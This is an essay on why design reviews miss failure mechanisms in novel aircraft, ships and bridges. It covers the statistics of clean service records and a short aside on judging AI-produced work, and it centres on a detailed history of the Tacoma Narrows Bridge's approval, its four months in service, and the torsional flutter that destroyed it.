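# Design flaws in novel aircraft, bridges and ships revealed only in service

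## How novel designs are approved, and what approval can miss

Before a new kind of bridge, ship or aircraft goes into use, people who did not design it examine the drawings, calculations and test results and decide whether anyone may build or use it. This is called a design review, and who does it varies by industry. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government regulator, must approve each new type of airliner before it may carry passengers. Ships usually go to a classification society, which sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures and certifies that they comply. For a large bridge, the owner typically hires consulting engineers, and the lenders may hire more.

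Most designs that pass review work in service. A few have passed and then failed in a way the review never considered, including the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the welded cargo ships of the Second World War and the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service. Experienced people approved all of these designs. How can competent reviewers miss the way a design will fail?

Approval can miss a design flaw partly because reviewers cannot check a design for safety in general. They check it against particular failure mechanisms, which are the physical processes by which a structure or machine fails. In fatigue, for example, a crack grows under repeated loads, each too small to break the part at once. In flutter, a structure oscillates and its motion makes the airflow feed energy into the oscillation. If neither the designers' calculations nor their tests represent a mechanism, it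 is an unmodelled mechanism, and reviewers will find no trace of it in the documents they are given, however carefully they read.

### The evidence a reviewer has

Reviewers can draw on calculation, tests, written rules and experience with similar designs. Novelty weakens each of these, though not in the same way.

Calculation starts from a list of loads, such as the structure's own weight, traffic, wind or cabin pressure. The designer works out the stress that these loads cause in each part and compares it with what the material can bear. A reviewer can repeat the arithmetic and question the list, but the calculation won't show either of them a way of failing that the equations leave out. In 1970 a section of the Cleddau Bridge in Wales, a hollow steel box girder, collapsed during construction and killed four workers. The main cause, according to the Institution of Engineers in Scotland's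 *Structural design failures*, was the buckling of a diaphragm, a plate across the inside of the box, at one of the piers. The designers' model could not have predicted this. Predicting it required modelling how the plates bent out of shape and how the steel yielded, which was difficult with the computers of 1970.

Engineers add a margin of strength to guard against surprises, and this often works. But the margin mainly covers foreseen loads that turn out larger than expected. If a crack grows with every flight, extra strength may only delay the failure.

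A physical test can reveal effects that the designer's calculations left out, because the specimen obeys all the laws of physics. But the result carries over to service only if the test is representative, meaning that its specimen and loads match those in service closely enough. In *The Aviation Paradox*, a study of how regulators come to trust airliners, the sociologist Downer (2017) uses a term from philosophy, the "problem of relevance", for the difficulty of knowing whether a test is representative. A test must resemble the real world in every respect that matters, and there is no complete list of those respects. His example is the bird-strike test, in which engineers run a jet engine up to full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue over the type, number and speed of the birds. Bird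 strikes and jet engines are both familiar, whereas testers of a new kind of machine have far less evidence about which details they can safely ignore.

Downer argues that even small doubts about a test matter when the claim is one of extreme reliability, because such a claim is close to saying that something will certainly never happen. He accepts that for most engineering these doubts are philosophical rather than practical, as the historians of engineering Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant have argued. Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer's argument seems right for an airliner, but it applies less obviously to a footbridge with a generous safety margin, where nobody needs to know the chance of collapse to nine decimal places.

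Written rules, such as codes of practice for bridges and the rules of the classification societies, record what a profession has learned, much of it from earlier failures. They let a reviewer check a great deal quickly, but because they record past experience, they tend to omit mechanisms that have not yet caused a failure. In the Cleddau case, two checks that looked independent had the same gap. The Institution of Engineers in Scotland notes that the behaviour in question was missing from both the validation of the designers' model and the code of practice.

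According to Downer, approval in civil aviation relies mostly on experience with similar designs. The FAA presents its approvals as the product of tests and models. In practice, he argues, its staff look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new type will be about as reliable as the old. He calls the process "actuarial more than it is predictive". It succeeds because manufacturers change so little at a time. For example, military aircraft used composite materials and electronic flight controls for decades before manufacturers put them into airliners.

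The regulator's guidance partly supports Downer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which covers an aircraft's systems and equipment but not the strength of its airframe, classes a system as "conventional" if its function, technology and intended use all closely resemble those of approved systems in common use. For a very simple and conventional installation, the applicant may be able to show that even a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable using only engineering judgment, supported by the satisfactory service of similar systems. Downer's description is a little too sweeping, though, because the guidance calls for a detailed analysis, usually with numbers, of every failure that could destroy the aircraft, except in conventional systems and a narrow class of complex systems that closely match an earlier one. For novel systems, where data to validate the analysis may not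 exist, it recommends extra caution in the analysis or the design, which the manufacturer may later relax in light of service experience. This caution helps with failures that the analyst has thought of but cannot quantify, but it does not help identify failures the analyst has missed.

Experience can also mislead because somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Whether a longer bridge of a familiar type is the small step it appears to be depends on which mechanisms grow with length, and a reviewer may not know which ones do.

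### Four ways to miss a mechanism

Sometimes nobody knew of the failure mechanism, so no reviewer could have put it on the list. It would be discovered only in service or in a test that happened to reproduce it.

Sometimes a review fails because the reviewers do not consult people in another field who have the relevant knowledge. Aircraft engineers, for instance, were already studying flutter when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was built. Asking an outsider is good advice, but it is hard to follow without some idea of whom to ask.

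Reviewers can also strike a mechanism off the list because they judge it too unlikely or too weak to matter. The Fukushima nuclear accident is a partial example. In Downer's account, the plant's safety assessments rested on mistaken assumptions about the risk of a tsunami and on the belief that the backup generators would fail independently of one another.

The remaining possibility is that engineers know the mechanism and test for it, but their test is unrepresentative. Downer writes that pressure tests on the Comet missed the cracking at its window corners because they did not accurately reproduce some important variables. Such a test can do more harm than no test, because it gives everyone a reason to stop looking.

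The first three of these correspond closely to a scheme that risk analysts already use. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to what one knows or believes. This includes events unknown to everyone, events that others know about, and events judged so improbable that people do not expect them. Offshore Norge's *Black swans*, a report for the Norwegian offshore industry to which Aven contributed, uses a similarly broad definition. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, argue that the term should be kept for events unknown to everyone, because the broader use is misleading and leads to poor risk management.

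If one word covers both what nobody could have known and what other engineers already knew, a failure to ask starts to look like bad luck. However one uses the word, the four situations need separating because they call for different remedies. A wider circle of reviewers would help when another field knows the mechanism, but not when no field does. Real cases do not always fit one category. Where one puts the welded ships depends on whose knowledge one counts, and after any accident it is tempting to find one person who had the answer and conclude that the profession had it too.

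Structures usually fall down for reasons other than unmodelled mechanisms. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that human errors "of one form or another" were the dominant reasons. That phrase could include some failures to consult another field. Still, anyone who studies only the famous cases of novel designs will overestimate how often failures come from physics that engineers didn't anticipate rather than from their mistakes.

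### How much a clean service record proves

If calculation, tests and rules can all miss the same mechanism, it is natural to rely on service instead and trust a design once it has run long enough without breaking. The time required can be stated fairly exactly.

If a design has a chance *p* of failing in each independent trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* after such a record is the value that would produce it one time in twenty, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n* the left-hand side is very nearly e^(−*np*), so *np* is about ln 20, or almost exactly 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. After 100 operations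 with no disasters, a surgeon can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a disaster rate above about 3%.

For an aircraft, each flying hour can be counted as a trial. Showing that a failure occurs at a rate below 1 in 10 million hours then takes about 30 million hours without that failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to fly that many hours.

According to the FAA, the figure of 1 in 10 million dates from the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was working out how to certify Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flying hours and estimated roughly that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so it set the limit for such accidents at 1 in 10 million flying hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed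 that there were at most a hundred catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share, 1 in a billion flying hours. The FAA still uses that number for failures that can be controlled statistically, but warns that meeting it is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Concorde never flew enough to confirm either figure. Only 14 entered service, and Downer puts their total at about 50,000 flights in 27 years, compared with about 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period. Even at four hours a flight, that makes 200,000 hours, less than one per cent of the 30 million required. Concorde's safety record looked excellent until one crashed in 2000, but it covered too few hours to be strong statistical evidence.

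Testing before service can also miss flaws. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a system with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years with ten copies running side by side, and 114 years with ten thousand. The paper makes an exception for systems that act rarely in service and that testers can exercise quickly. Engineers can sometimes shorten structural tests in a similar way, because a rig can repeat many years of loads in weeks, but the test covers only the loads they thought to apply.

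Regulators arrive at very small failure probabilities by multiplication. If one component fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000, then two of them, working in parallel and failing independently, both fail with a probability of 1 in 100 million. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. Downer points out that birds fly in flocks, so a bird in one engine makes a bird in the other more likely. An unmodelled failure mechanism is likely to link failures even more strongly, because two copies of the same part have the same flaw. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability one can claim for software with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

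Some statisticians think the 3/*n* rule is too pessimistic. It gives a bound rather than a best estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use whatever else is known about the risk, and that a deliberately conservative bound can backfire when it is used in a later decision. Both criticisms are fair. For a conventional aircraft, the record of its predecessors provides a great deal of further evidence, which is why people trust it without waiting for a century of service. The relevance of that record to a novel design is in doubt, so the objection is weaker in the cases where the bound is most discouraging.

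Even this rule is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that all hours are alike. A thousand aircraft with a thousand hours each have flown a million hours in total, but none has flown long enough to show a crack that takes five thousand hours to grow.

### Judging work that nobody can fully test

In machine learning, the generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and judging whether it is good. Researchers usually expect judging to be easier. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this to search, since the producer must find a solution among a vast number of possibilities, while the judge has only one candidate to check. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence from advanced mathematics, where three AI models were correct more often when grading the steps of their own solutions than when solving, as judged by human annotators.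 But judging is not always easier. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that where many answers are acceptable, a producer needs to find only one, while a judge must be able to tell borderline good answers from borderline bad ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that relying on the gap is fragile when the judge is imperfect, and refers to work in which the ability to produce ran ahead of the ability to check.

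Anyone who wants to use AI for work they could not do themselves depends on that work being easier to check than to do. Some work is much easier to check, and the check is reliable, as when a computer checks a formal mathematical proof line by line. A novel bridge or aircraft is close to the opposite extreme. Many designs would work, which helps the designer but not the reviewer, and the only exact check is service, when people are already using the design. Before then, the reviewer has only an approximate judgment based on calculations, tests, rules and precedents. *Rubric Curriculum RL* states that selecting work by an approximate judgment raises its expected quality without guaranteeing that any given piece is correct. The reviewer is also likely to overlook what the designer overlooked if both learned from the same textbooks and codes, whether they are people or machines.

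## Tacoma Narrows: how a slender bridge was approved, 1938 to 1940

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a suspension bridge across an arm of Puget Sound in Washington State. It opened on 1 July 1940 and fell on 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was among the most respected suspension bridge engineers in the United States, and other engineers had reviewed his design before construction began. They had considered the wind only as a steady push from the side, although wind had wrecked suspension bridges a century earlier by setting them in motion.

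### Wind and the early suspension bridges

In a suspension bridge, the roadway, or deck, hangs from cables that run over two towers to anchorages on the shore. A light deck bends easily, and wind can make it heave up and down or twist. Windstorms destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, seven in Europe and three in the United States, according to the online *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* by Washington State's transport department (WSDOT). The earliest reports concern a bridge at Dryburgh Abbey in Scotland. In 1854 a storm destroyed Charles Ellet's bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling, according to a letter in American Scientist's *Errors Bridge Centuries* (2009).

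British railways avoided suspension bridges partly because wind tended to destroy their roadways, according to *Success & Failure* (The Bent of Tau Beta Pi, 2007). The German-American engineer John Roebling made his suspension bridges heavy and stiff, and he designed the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, to be stable in wind. Its stiffness came partly from stiffening trusses, deep steel lattices that run along the deck.

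After 1889 no major suspension bridge fell for half a century, and engineers gradually forgot why bridges had been made stiff. WSDOT writes that by the 1930s the leading designers believed heavy traffic and poor workmanship had brought down the early bridges. The historian David Billington found "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all". Many designers had kept deep trusses to carry heavy loads such as trains, and these trusses also gave unintended protection against wind-driven motion. An engineer who thought a truss served only to carry traffic would see no danger in removing it once the traffic became lighter.

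Engineers had simply forgotten the old failures, according to J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University who published a survey of more than a century of them within four months of the collapse. But even an engineer who remembered the Wheeling bridge might have thought it irrelevant, because its span was 1,010 feet, little more than a third of the one at Tacoma. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, the report of the federal inquiry, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) wrote that earlier bridges that failed in the wind had been much lighter and shorter, and that nobody had realised the same forces would affect a bridge of this size.

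### Why a heavy span seemed to need little stiffening

Moisseiff based his design on deflection theory, which accounts for how far the cables and deck move, or deflect, under load. The theory came from the Austrian engineer Josef Melan. According to Griggs (2022), in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, Moisseiff translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge in New York, which opened in 1909.

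If a heavy truck stops a quarter of the way across a suspension bridge, the cable dips there and rises elsewhere, and the deck follows. A stiffening truss limits this movement by spreading the truck's weight along the cable. The older calculation assumed that the cable kept its original shape and that the truss therefore resisted all the bending from an uneven load.

In reality the cable helps, because its tension tends to restore its shape when a load distorts it, just as a tight washing line resists a push better than a slack one. If *H* is the horizontal pull in the cables and *v* is how far the deck sinks at some point, the truss must resist roughly *H* × *v* less bending there than the older method would give.

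Most of this pull comes from the bridge's own weight. For an evenly loaded cable, the pull is *H* = *wL*²/8*f*, where *w* is the weight per foot, *L* the span and *f* the sag, or how far the cable hangs below the tower tops. A long, heavy span with a shallow sag therefore has a very large pull in its cables, and traffic barely disturbs it. On the George Washington Bridge of 1931, Othmar Ammann left out the deck trusses almost entirely and relied on the bridge's weight instead.

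Moisseiff used the same reasoning at Tacoma. He lengthened the main span in the state's earlier design from 2,600 to 2,800 feet and reduced the sag from 260 to 232 feet. By the formula, these changes increase the pull by about 30 per cent for the same weight per foot. He wrote that with such measures "the stiffening trusses may practically be omitted".

His deck was light, which counted against it, but deflection theory depends on how the bridge's weight compares with the weight of its traffic. With only two lanes, Tacoma would carry little traffic, so even a light bridge could count as heavy by this measure. The comparison is reasonable for cars and trucks but not for wind, because the force of wind on a bridge does not depend on how much traffic it carries.

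Moisseiff and his colleague Frederick Lienhard had extended the theory to wind. When wind pushes the deck sideways, the cables take part of the force, so even a narrow deck can resist it. *November 7, 1940* (APS News, 2016) explains that Moisseiff and Lienhard assumed wind would push the bridge sideways and not up and down, so their theory did not model wind-driven heaving and twisting. The federal inquiry, whose conclusions Griggs reprints, found that the usual criteria for stiffness under steady forces do not necessarily apply to changing ones.

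### Two designs for the Narrows

Clark Eldridge, the state highway department's lead engineer for the project, worked on the first design from late 1937 to the spring of 1938. He proposed a conventional suspension bridge with stiffening trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. Traffic surveys justified only two lanes, so any bridge over the Narrows would be long and narrow. Eldridge's design was already much narrower for its length than the Golden Gate Bridge.

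Moisseiff kept the 39-foot distance between the cables and the 26-foot roadway. He replaced the trusses with plate girders, solid walls of steel only 8 feet deep. He told the federal authorities that his changes would cut the cost to $7 million. The table compares both designs with three large bridges of the same decade, using WSDOT's dimensions.

| Bridge | Main span | Depth of truss or girder | Depth to span | Width | Width to span |
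|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows, Eldridge's design | 2,600 ft | 25 ft | 1:104 | 39 ft | 1:66 |
| Tacoma Narrows, as built (1940) | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 1:350 | 39 ft | 1:72 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 1:209 | 74 ft | 1:31 |
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 1:168 | 90 ft | 1:47 |
| George Washington (1931) | 3,500 ft | no stiffening truss | – | 106 ft | 1:33 |

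The entry for the George Washington Bridge's depth is based on a description by the engineers who reviewed Moisseiff's design in 1938. WSDOT lists the depth as 36 feet, which conflicts with that description.

Each of the other large bridges had at least one feature that Tacoma lacked. The George Washington Bridge had no truss but was wide and heavy. The Golden Gate was fairly narrow but had a truss three times as deep as Tacoma's girders. The most similar was the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, the first suspension bridge with solid plate girders, but it was more than twice as wide in proportion to its span. Moisseiff had consulted on all three, but he had never before been the principal designer of a large suspension bridge.

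### The reviews of 1938

The Washington Toll Bridge Authority, the state body responsible for the bridge, could not pay for it alone. In May 1938 it submitted Eldridge's design to two federal agencies, asking the Public Works Administration (PWA) for a grant and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) for a loan. The PWA approved a grant in June on condition that the state hire outside consultants. The state chose Moisseiff as the consultant for everything above the piers.

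How Moisseiff came to be chosen is disputed. Eldridge later wrote that Moisseiff and the firm that became his partner on the project had already gone to the PWA and offered a cheaper bridge. J. J. Madigan of the PWA denied that the agency had expressed a preference for any engineer or firm. Griggs thinks Eldridge was probably closer to the truth, but concedes that nobody knows. Either way, the federal money came to only $6.4 million, far less than Eldridge had estimated his own bridge would cost.

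When Moisseiff's plans arrived, the highway department's engineers called them "fundamentally unsound", according to WSDOT. They complained that the bridge would be lighter and narrower than any before it, to save money. Lacey Murrow, the department's director, then had three engineers review the design. They reported on 31 August 1938.

The three reviewers wrote that they had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and stiffening trusses, and that they had full confidence in Moisseiff. They discussed the unprecedented narrowness and decided that it "should give no concern". They believed deflection theory had proved that the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could move sideways in the wind without frightening drivers. The bridge's own weight accounted for about six-sevenths of the stress in the cables, which they took as a sign that the bridge was stiff and had little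 need for a deep truss. They thought the span could be considerably longer at the same width.

The bridge was designed for a severe wind load. WSDOT reports that it could withstand a wind of 120 miles per hour, which would push the deck about 20 feet sideways, while the Golden Gate Bridge could move 13.5 feet. The pressure of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so the 42-mile-per-hour wind of 7 November pushed on the bridge only about an eighth as hard as the design wind. Ammann and his colleagues confirmed in 1941 that the bridge could safely resist all the steady forces that designers usually considered. A reviewer with time to check every stress would therefore probably have approved it too.

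Theodore Condron, whom the Tacoma newspaper The News Tribune (1940) identified as the RFC's consulting engineer, made the most specific objection that survives from the reviews. In his report of 21 September 1938, he wrote that he could find no large bridge as narrow for its length, and he thought this lack of precedent left the design open to criticism. But he did not claim to be qualified to analyse a long-span suspension bridge, and he hesitated to criticise an engineer of Moisseiff's reputation.

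Condron went to Berkeley to try to settle the doubt, because the University of California had tested models of suspension bridges. He asked Professor R. E. Davis how far the deck would move. Davis was reasonably confident that the sideways movement would not trouble drivers and that Moisseiff's calculations would closely match the real bridge. The university's published results also supported deflection theory, putting its error at no more than about 10 per cent for the bending of the truss. This was good evidence, but only about steady loads, which the theory already covered. Condron had no reason to ask about wind-driven motion.

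Condron concluded that the design was "probably technically sound notwithstanding its narrowness", but he recommended that the Authority seriously consider widening the roadway from 26 feet to 30 before letting the contract. The Authority opened construction bids six days later, and the roadway remained 26 feet wide. Condron had no answer to the argument that the three reviewers had already made. He could say that the bridge was unlike others, but he could not say how that difference might cause it to fail.

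Condron's proposal might not have saved the bridge. Four more feet of width would have changed the ratio of width to span from 1:72 to about 1:65, still far narrower than the Golden Gate. Eldridge's design was just as narrow for its span, yet engineers who have studied it believe its deep trusses would have kept it standing, according to WSDOT. The 1950 replacement doesn't show which dimension mattered more, because its trusses were both deeper and wider, according to *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, from the American Society of Civil Engineers. Condron was right that the bridge went beyond past experience, but its shallow depth may have mattered more than the narrow width he wanted to change.

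Downer's account of aviation, in which approval relies on a new design's resemblance to old ones, helps explain what went wrong here. The reviewers had a correct warning from comparison with existing bridges, but they overruled it because a theory seemed to explain why the old proportions no longer mattered, and they trusted the man applying it.

The design passed several checks, but none was an independent test of whether deflection theory left anything out. The three reviewers relied on Moisseiff's calculations, Condron relied on Moisseiff's reputation and on other engineers' praise for his methods, and the two federal agencies relied on the consultants.

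The federal inquiry found the PWA and the RFC "entirely justified" in assuming, from the consultants' experience and reputation, that the design was adequate. It is hard to blame a lender for trusting Moisseiff, the field's leading expert. But Ammann, one of the inquiry's three members, was hardly a detached judge of Moisseiff. The two had worked together extensively, and Ammann had himself designed the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which also moved in the wind.

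### Four months in service

Workers completed the steel floor in early May 1940, before the bridge was finished, and noticed that it bounced. The contractors told Moisseiff about it, and he assured them that it was not a problem.

According to WSDOT, David Glenn, the PWA's field engineer in Tacoma, submitted a report warning of faults in the design and refused to recommend that the agency accept the bridge. The PWA and the Toll Bridge Authority accepted it anyway. In January 1941, two weeks after his warning made headlines, the PWA fired him.

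Even a wind of 3 or 4 miles per hour could set the roadway moving. Waves two or three feet high, and occasionally five, travelled along the main span for anywhere from a few moments to six or eight hours. Stronger winds did not seem to bring larger waves. Drivers saw the car in front disappear into a trough and rise again. Some people avoided the bridge, while others travelled miles to ride on it, and people nicknamed it Galloping Gertie.

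Engineers tried three remedies, none of which did much to calm the deck. They fitted hydraulic buffers between the deck and the towers to damp its lengthwise motion. They ran diagonal ties from the main cables to the girders at the middle of the span. They also used cables to anchor the side spans to 50-ton concrete blocks, but these cables snapped in the first windstorm.

Moisseiff told the Authority that he had seen similar but smaller movements on two other recent bridges, Deer Isle in Maine and Bronx-Whitestone, but he apparently had no remedy to suggest. The comparison was reassuring because both bridges were still standing. It could also have been a warning, since both had shallow plate girders and Tacoma was the most slender of the three.

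Eldridge, who had opposed the design, also told a newspaper that the motion was harmless. He explained that the main span could rise and fall ten feet or more as the temperature changed, so the design already allowed for the strain of a four-foot bounce. His argument considered only how far the deck moved. A deck behaves differently when it heaves several times a minute than when it sinks ten feet over a season, and the motion itself still needed an explanation.

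The Authority had asked Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to find a way to reduce the movement. He built a 54-foot model of the bridge and ran wind tunnel tests. This was the first investigation of the bridge that could have revealed wind-driven motion before it destroyed the structure, but it began only after the design was fixed.

The models sometimes twisted. Farquharson later told reporters that if the real bridge ever moved that way, "it would be the end of the bridge". According to APS News, the bridge itself had been fairly calm through October, even in winds of 50 miles per hour.

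Farquharson's preliminary results led him to suggest either drilling holes in the girders to let the wind through or covering their flat sides with rounded fairings. The Authority chose the fairings and had ordered the steel by early November. Ammann and his colleagues found inconclusive evidence on whether the fairings would have helped, and some indication that they would have made the bridge less stable against twisting.

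Early on 7 November the wind was blowing steadily at 38 miles per hour, and by ten o'clock it had reached 42. Farquharson was at the bridge with a film camera. The deck was rising and falling through about three feet, 38 times a minute, which he thought abnormal. Shortly after ten the motion suddenly changed, and the main span began to twist about 12 times a minute, with one edge of the roadway rising as the other fell. At its worst the roadway tilted 45 degrees in each direction. Engineers now generally attribute this to torsional (twisting) flutter.

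The inquiry concluded that the first part to fail was probably the band that held the diagonal ties to the north cable at the middle of the span. The band slipped along the cable, which probably started the twisting.

Officials had closed the bridge by then, but three people were still on it. Leonard Coatsworth, a newspaper reporter, abandoned his car and crawled to safety, as did Arthur Hagen and Judy Jacox. Farquharson tried to rescue the dog in Coatsworth's car, but it bit him and would not leave. The bridge withstood the twisting for about an hour. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway fell into Puget Sound, and about six minutes later almost all the rest of the main span followed, according to Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*. The dog was the only casualty. Without the main span's weight to balance the pull of the side spans, the towers leaned 12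 feet towards the shore.

Moisseiff said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse". David Steinman, another leading suspension bridge designer, said the entire profession shared the responsibility.

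## Why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart, and how wind testing changed

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed because of torsional flutter, in which the deck's twisting changed the airflow around it, which twisted it further. For decades, physics textbooks attributed the collapse to resonance instead. Researchers still disagree about how the twisting started.

### How a steady wind can drive a twist

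Imagine a short length of deck that can rotate about its centre line. If it tilts by an angle θ, the cables and girders push it back towards level. Friction in the structure takes energy out of the movement, which engineers call damping. The wind adds a turning force, and the simplest assumption is that this force is proportional to how fast the deck is twisting. The equation of motion is then

θ″ + *b*θ′ + ω²θ = *a*θ′

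Here θ′ is the twisting speed and θ″ is the rate at which that speed changes. The number *b* measures the structure's damping, and ω sets its natural frequency, the rate at which the deck would twist to and fro if something disturbed it and let go. The number *a* measures the effect of the wind and depends on the wind speed and the shape of the deck. Since *a* and *b* both multiply θ′, they combine:

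θ″ + (*b* − *a*)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

The difference *b* − *a* is the net damping. A mathematics handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the solution:

θ = *A*e^((*a* − *b*)*t*/2) cos(Ω*t* − φ)

*A* and φ depend on how the motion starts, and Ω is close to ω when the net damping is small. In a light wind *a* is smaller than *b*, so the exponent is negative and any twist dies away. At the critical wind speed *a* equals *b*. Above that speed *a* exceeds *b*, so the net damping is negative and each swing is larger than the last. The energy of the motion changes at a rate proportional to (*a* − *b*)θ′², so above the critical speed the wind supplies energy faster than friction removes it.

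This growth can be quick. The bridge twisted once every five seconds, so if each swing had been 5 per cent larger than the one before, the twist would have doubled about every 70 seconds. The equation holds only for small angles, and on a real bridge other effects eventually slow the growth.

The wind can do this without gusting in rhythm. In *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, Green and Unruh compare the effect to a violin, where the steady pull of the bow keeps the string vibrating at the string's own frequency.

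### Checking the resonance explanation

Resonance requires a force that repeats at its own rate, and that rate must match the structure's natural frequency, as with well-timed pushes on a child's swing. Two days after the collapse, the New York Times compared the bridge to a pendulum that someone taps at the right moments. This may have been the first time anyone blamed resonance, according to Olson and colleagues. STRUCTURE magazine (2018) suggests that two earlier bridge failures under marching soldiers, at Broughton in 1831 and Angers in 1850, may have encouraged the idea. In the early 1960s the physicist Franklin Miller brought the film of the collapse into classrooms with a title reading "Start of resonance vibration", and David Halliday and Robert Resnick used the bridge to illustrate resonance in their widely used textbooks.

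A steady wind could acquire a rhythm through vortex shedding. When air flows past a blunt object, swirls called vortices break away from its top and bottom in turn, and each gives the object a small tug. The frequency is

*f* = *St* × *U*/*h*

where *U* is the wind speed, *h* is the height of the object and *St*, the Strouhal number, depends on its shape. For the Tacoma deck held still, Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, calculated a Strouhal number of 0.111. The girders were 8 feet deep, and 42 miles per hour is 61.6 feet per second, so the vortices would have broken away about 0.85 times a second (0.85 Hz). The engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan put the figure at about 1 Hz in a 1991 article that did much to discredit the resonance explanation. The bridge twisted at 0.2 Hz, less than a quarter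 of either frequency.

By the same formula, the vortices would have matched the frequency of the twist at a wind speed of about 10 miles per hour. The bridge must have met such winds many times in its four months, yet witnesses had not seen it twist before.

Olson and colleagues found that the standard video copies run the twisting scenes 50 per cent too fast, showing 18 cycles a minute rather than the 12 that Farquharson timed with a stopwatch. Even 18 cycles a minute is only 0.3 Hz, still far too slow to match the vortices.

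Billah and Scanlan argued that the bridge drove its own oscillation by interacting with the wind. Their argument doesn't depend on the exact Strouhal number, because resonance is strongest at one wind speed and fades on either side of it, while flutter keeps getting stronger above a critical speed. Wind tunnel tests for the federal inquiry had already supported flutter. *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) describes how Professor Dunn of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) set a model of a short length of the deck twisting and measured its damping. According to Green and Unruh, the damping changed from positive to negative at a critical wind speed and became steadily more negative above it.

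The inquiry's engineers called resonance "improbable" in 1941, according to APS News. Physics teaching took half a century to reflect this, and Song and colleagues found a 2016 fluid mechanics textbook that still gave resonance as the cause.

Resonance may explain the earlier up-and-down motion, though. On the last morning the deck was heaving at 38 cycles a minute, or 0.63 Hz, which is much closer to the vortex frequency of 0.85 Hz. When the two frequencies are fairly close, vortices can start forming in time with the structure's motion, an effect called lock-in. Song and colleagues conclude that lock-in caused the heaving. Their simulated deck heaved at 0.78 Hz, or 47 cycles a minute, and they attribute the difference to uncertain measurements in 1940. That seems a large error for an observer with a stopwatch and targets along the bridge. The 1941 inquiry thought that turbulence in the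 wind had probably caused the heaving. Lock-in seems the better explanation, but the measured and simulated frequencies differ too much to confirm it.

### Vortices made by the moving deck

Vortices could still have contributed to the twisting even if resonance did not, because a moving deck also creates vortices at the frequency of its own motion. Larsen (2000), in *Aerodynamics of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, used these vortices to explain the source of the negative damping.

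In Larsen's model, as Green and Unruh describe it, a vortex forms at the upwind edge each time the deck swings through level. If that edge is rising, the vortex forms above the deck. The vortex's low pressure pulls the deck towards it, and the vortex drifts downwind at about a quarter of the wind speed. In a 42-mile-per-hour wind, a vortex would have crossed the 39-foot deck in about two and a half seconds, half the time the deck took to complete a full cycle of twisting.

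This timing was nearly ideal for adding energy to the twisting. While the upwind edge was rising, the vortex was over that half of the deck and pulled it up. By the time the deck rotated back and the downwind edge was rising, the vortex had reached that side and pulled it up too. Half a cycle after the first vortex formed, another formed under the deck and pulled each side down as it fell.

In a slower wind, the vortex takes longer to cross the deck and pulls against the deck's motion for more of that time. At the critical speed, it crosses in exactly one full cycle and assists the motion as much as it opposes it. The calculated critical speed for Tacoma is about 21 miles per hour, half the speed of the wind that destroyed the bridge. According to WSDOT, torsional flutter usually needs winds of around 100 miles per hour.

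The film provides some direct evidence for these vortices. As the concrete roadway broke up, it threw dust into the air, and Green and Unruh found a few frames in which the dust swirls across the deck in a large vortex. The vortex passed the middle of the deck in less than one cycle, as the explanation requires.

Green and Unruh think Larsen's model works near the critical speed but in stronger winds doesn't match the damping that the inquiry measured in 1941. In their version, the vortex grows behind the upwind girder and starts to drift only when the deck reverses direction. Their model fits the 1941 measurements much better, though they adjusted its overall strength to match the data and chose the balance between its two parts from their own simulations. They estimate that some of the simulated points could be off by 30 to 50 per cent. The film and the measurements support their general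 picture of the airflow more strongly than their formula.

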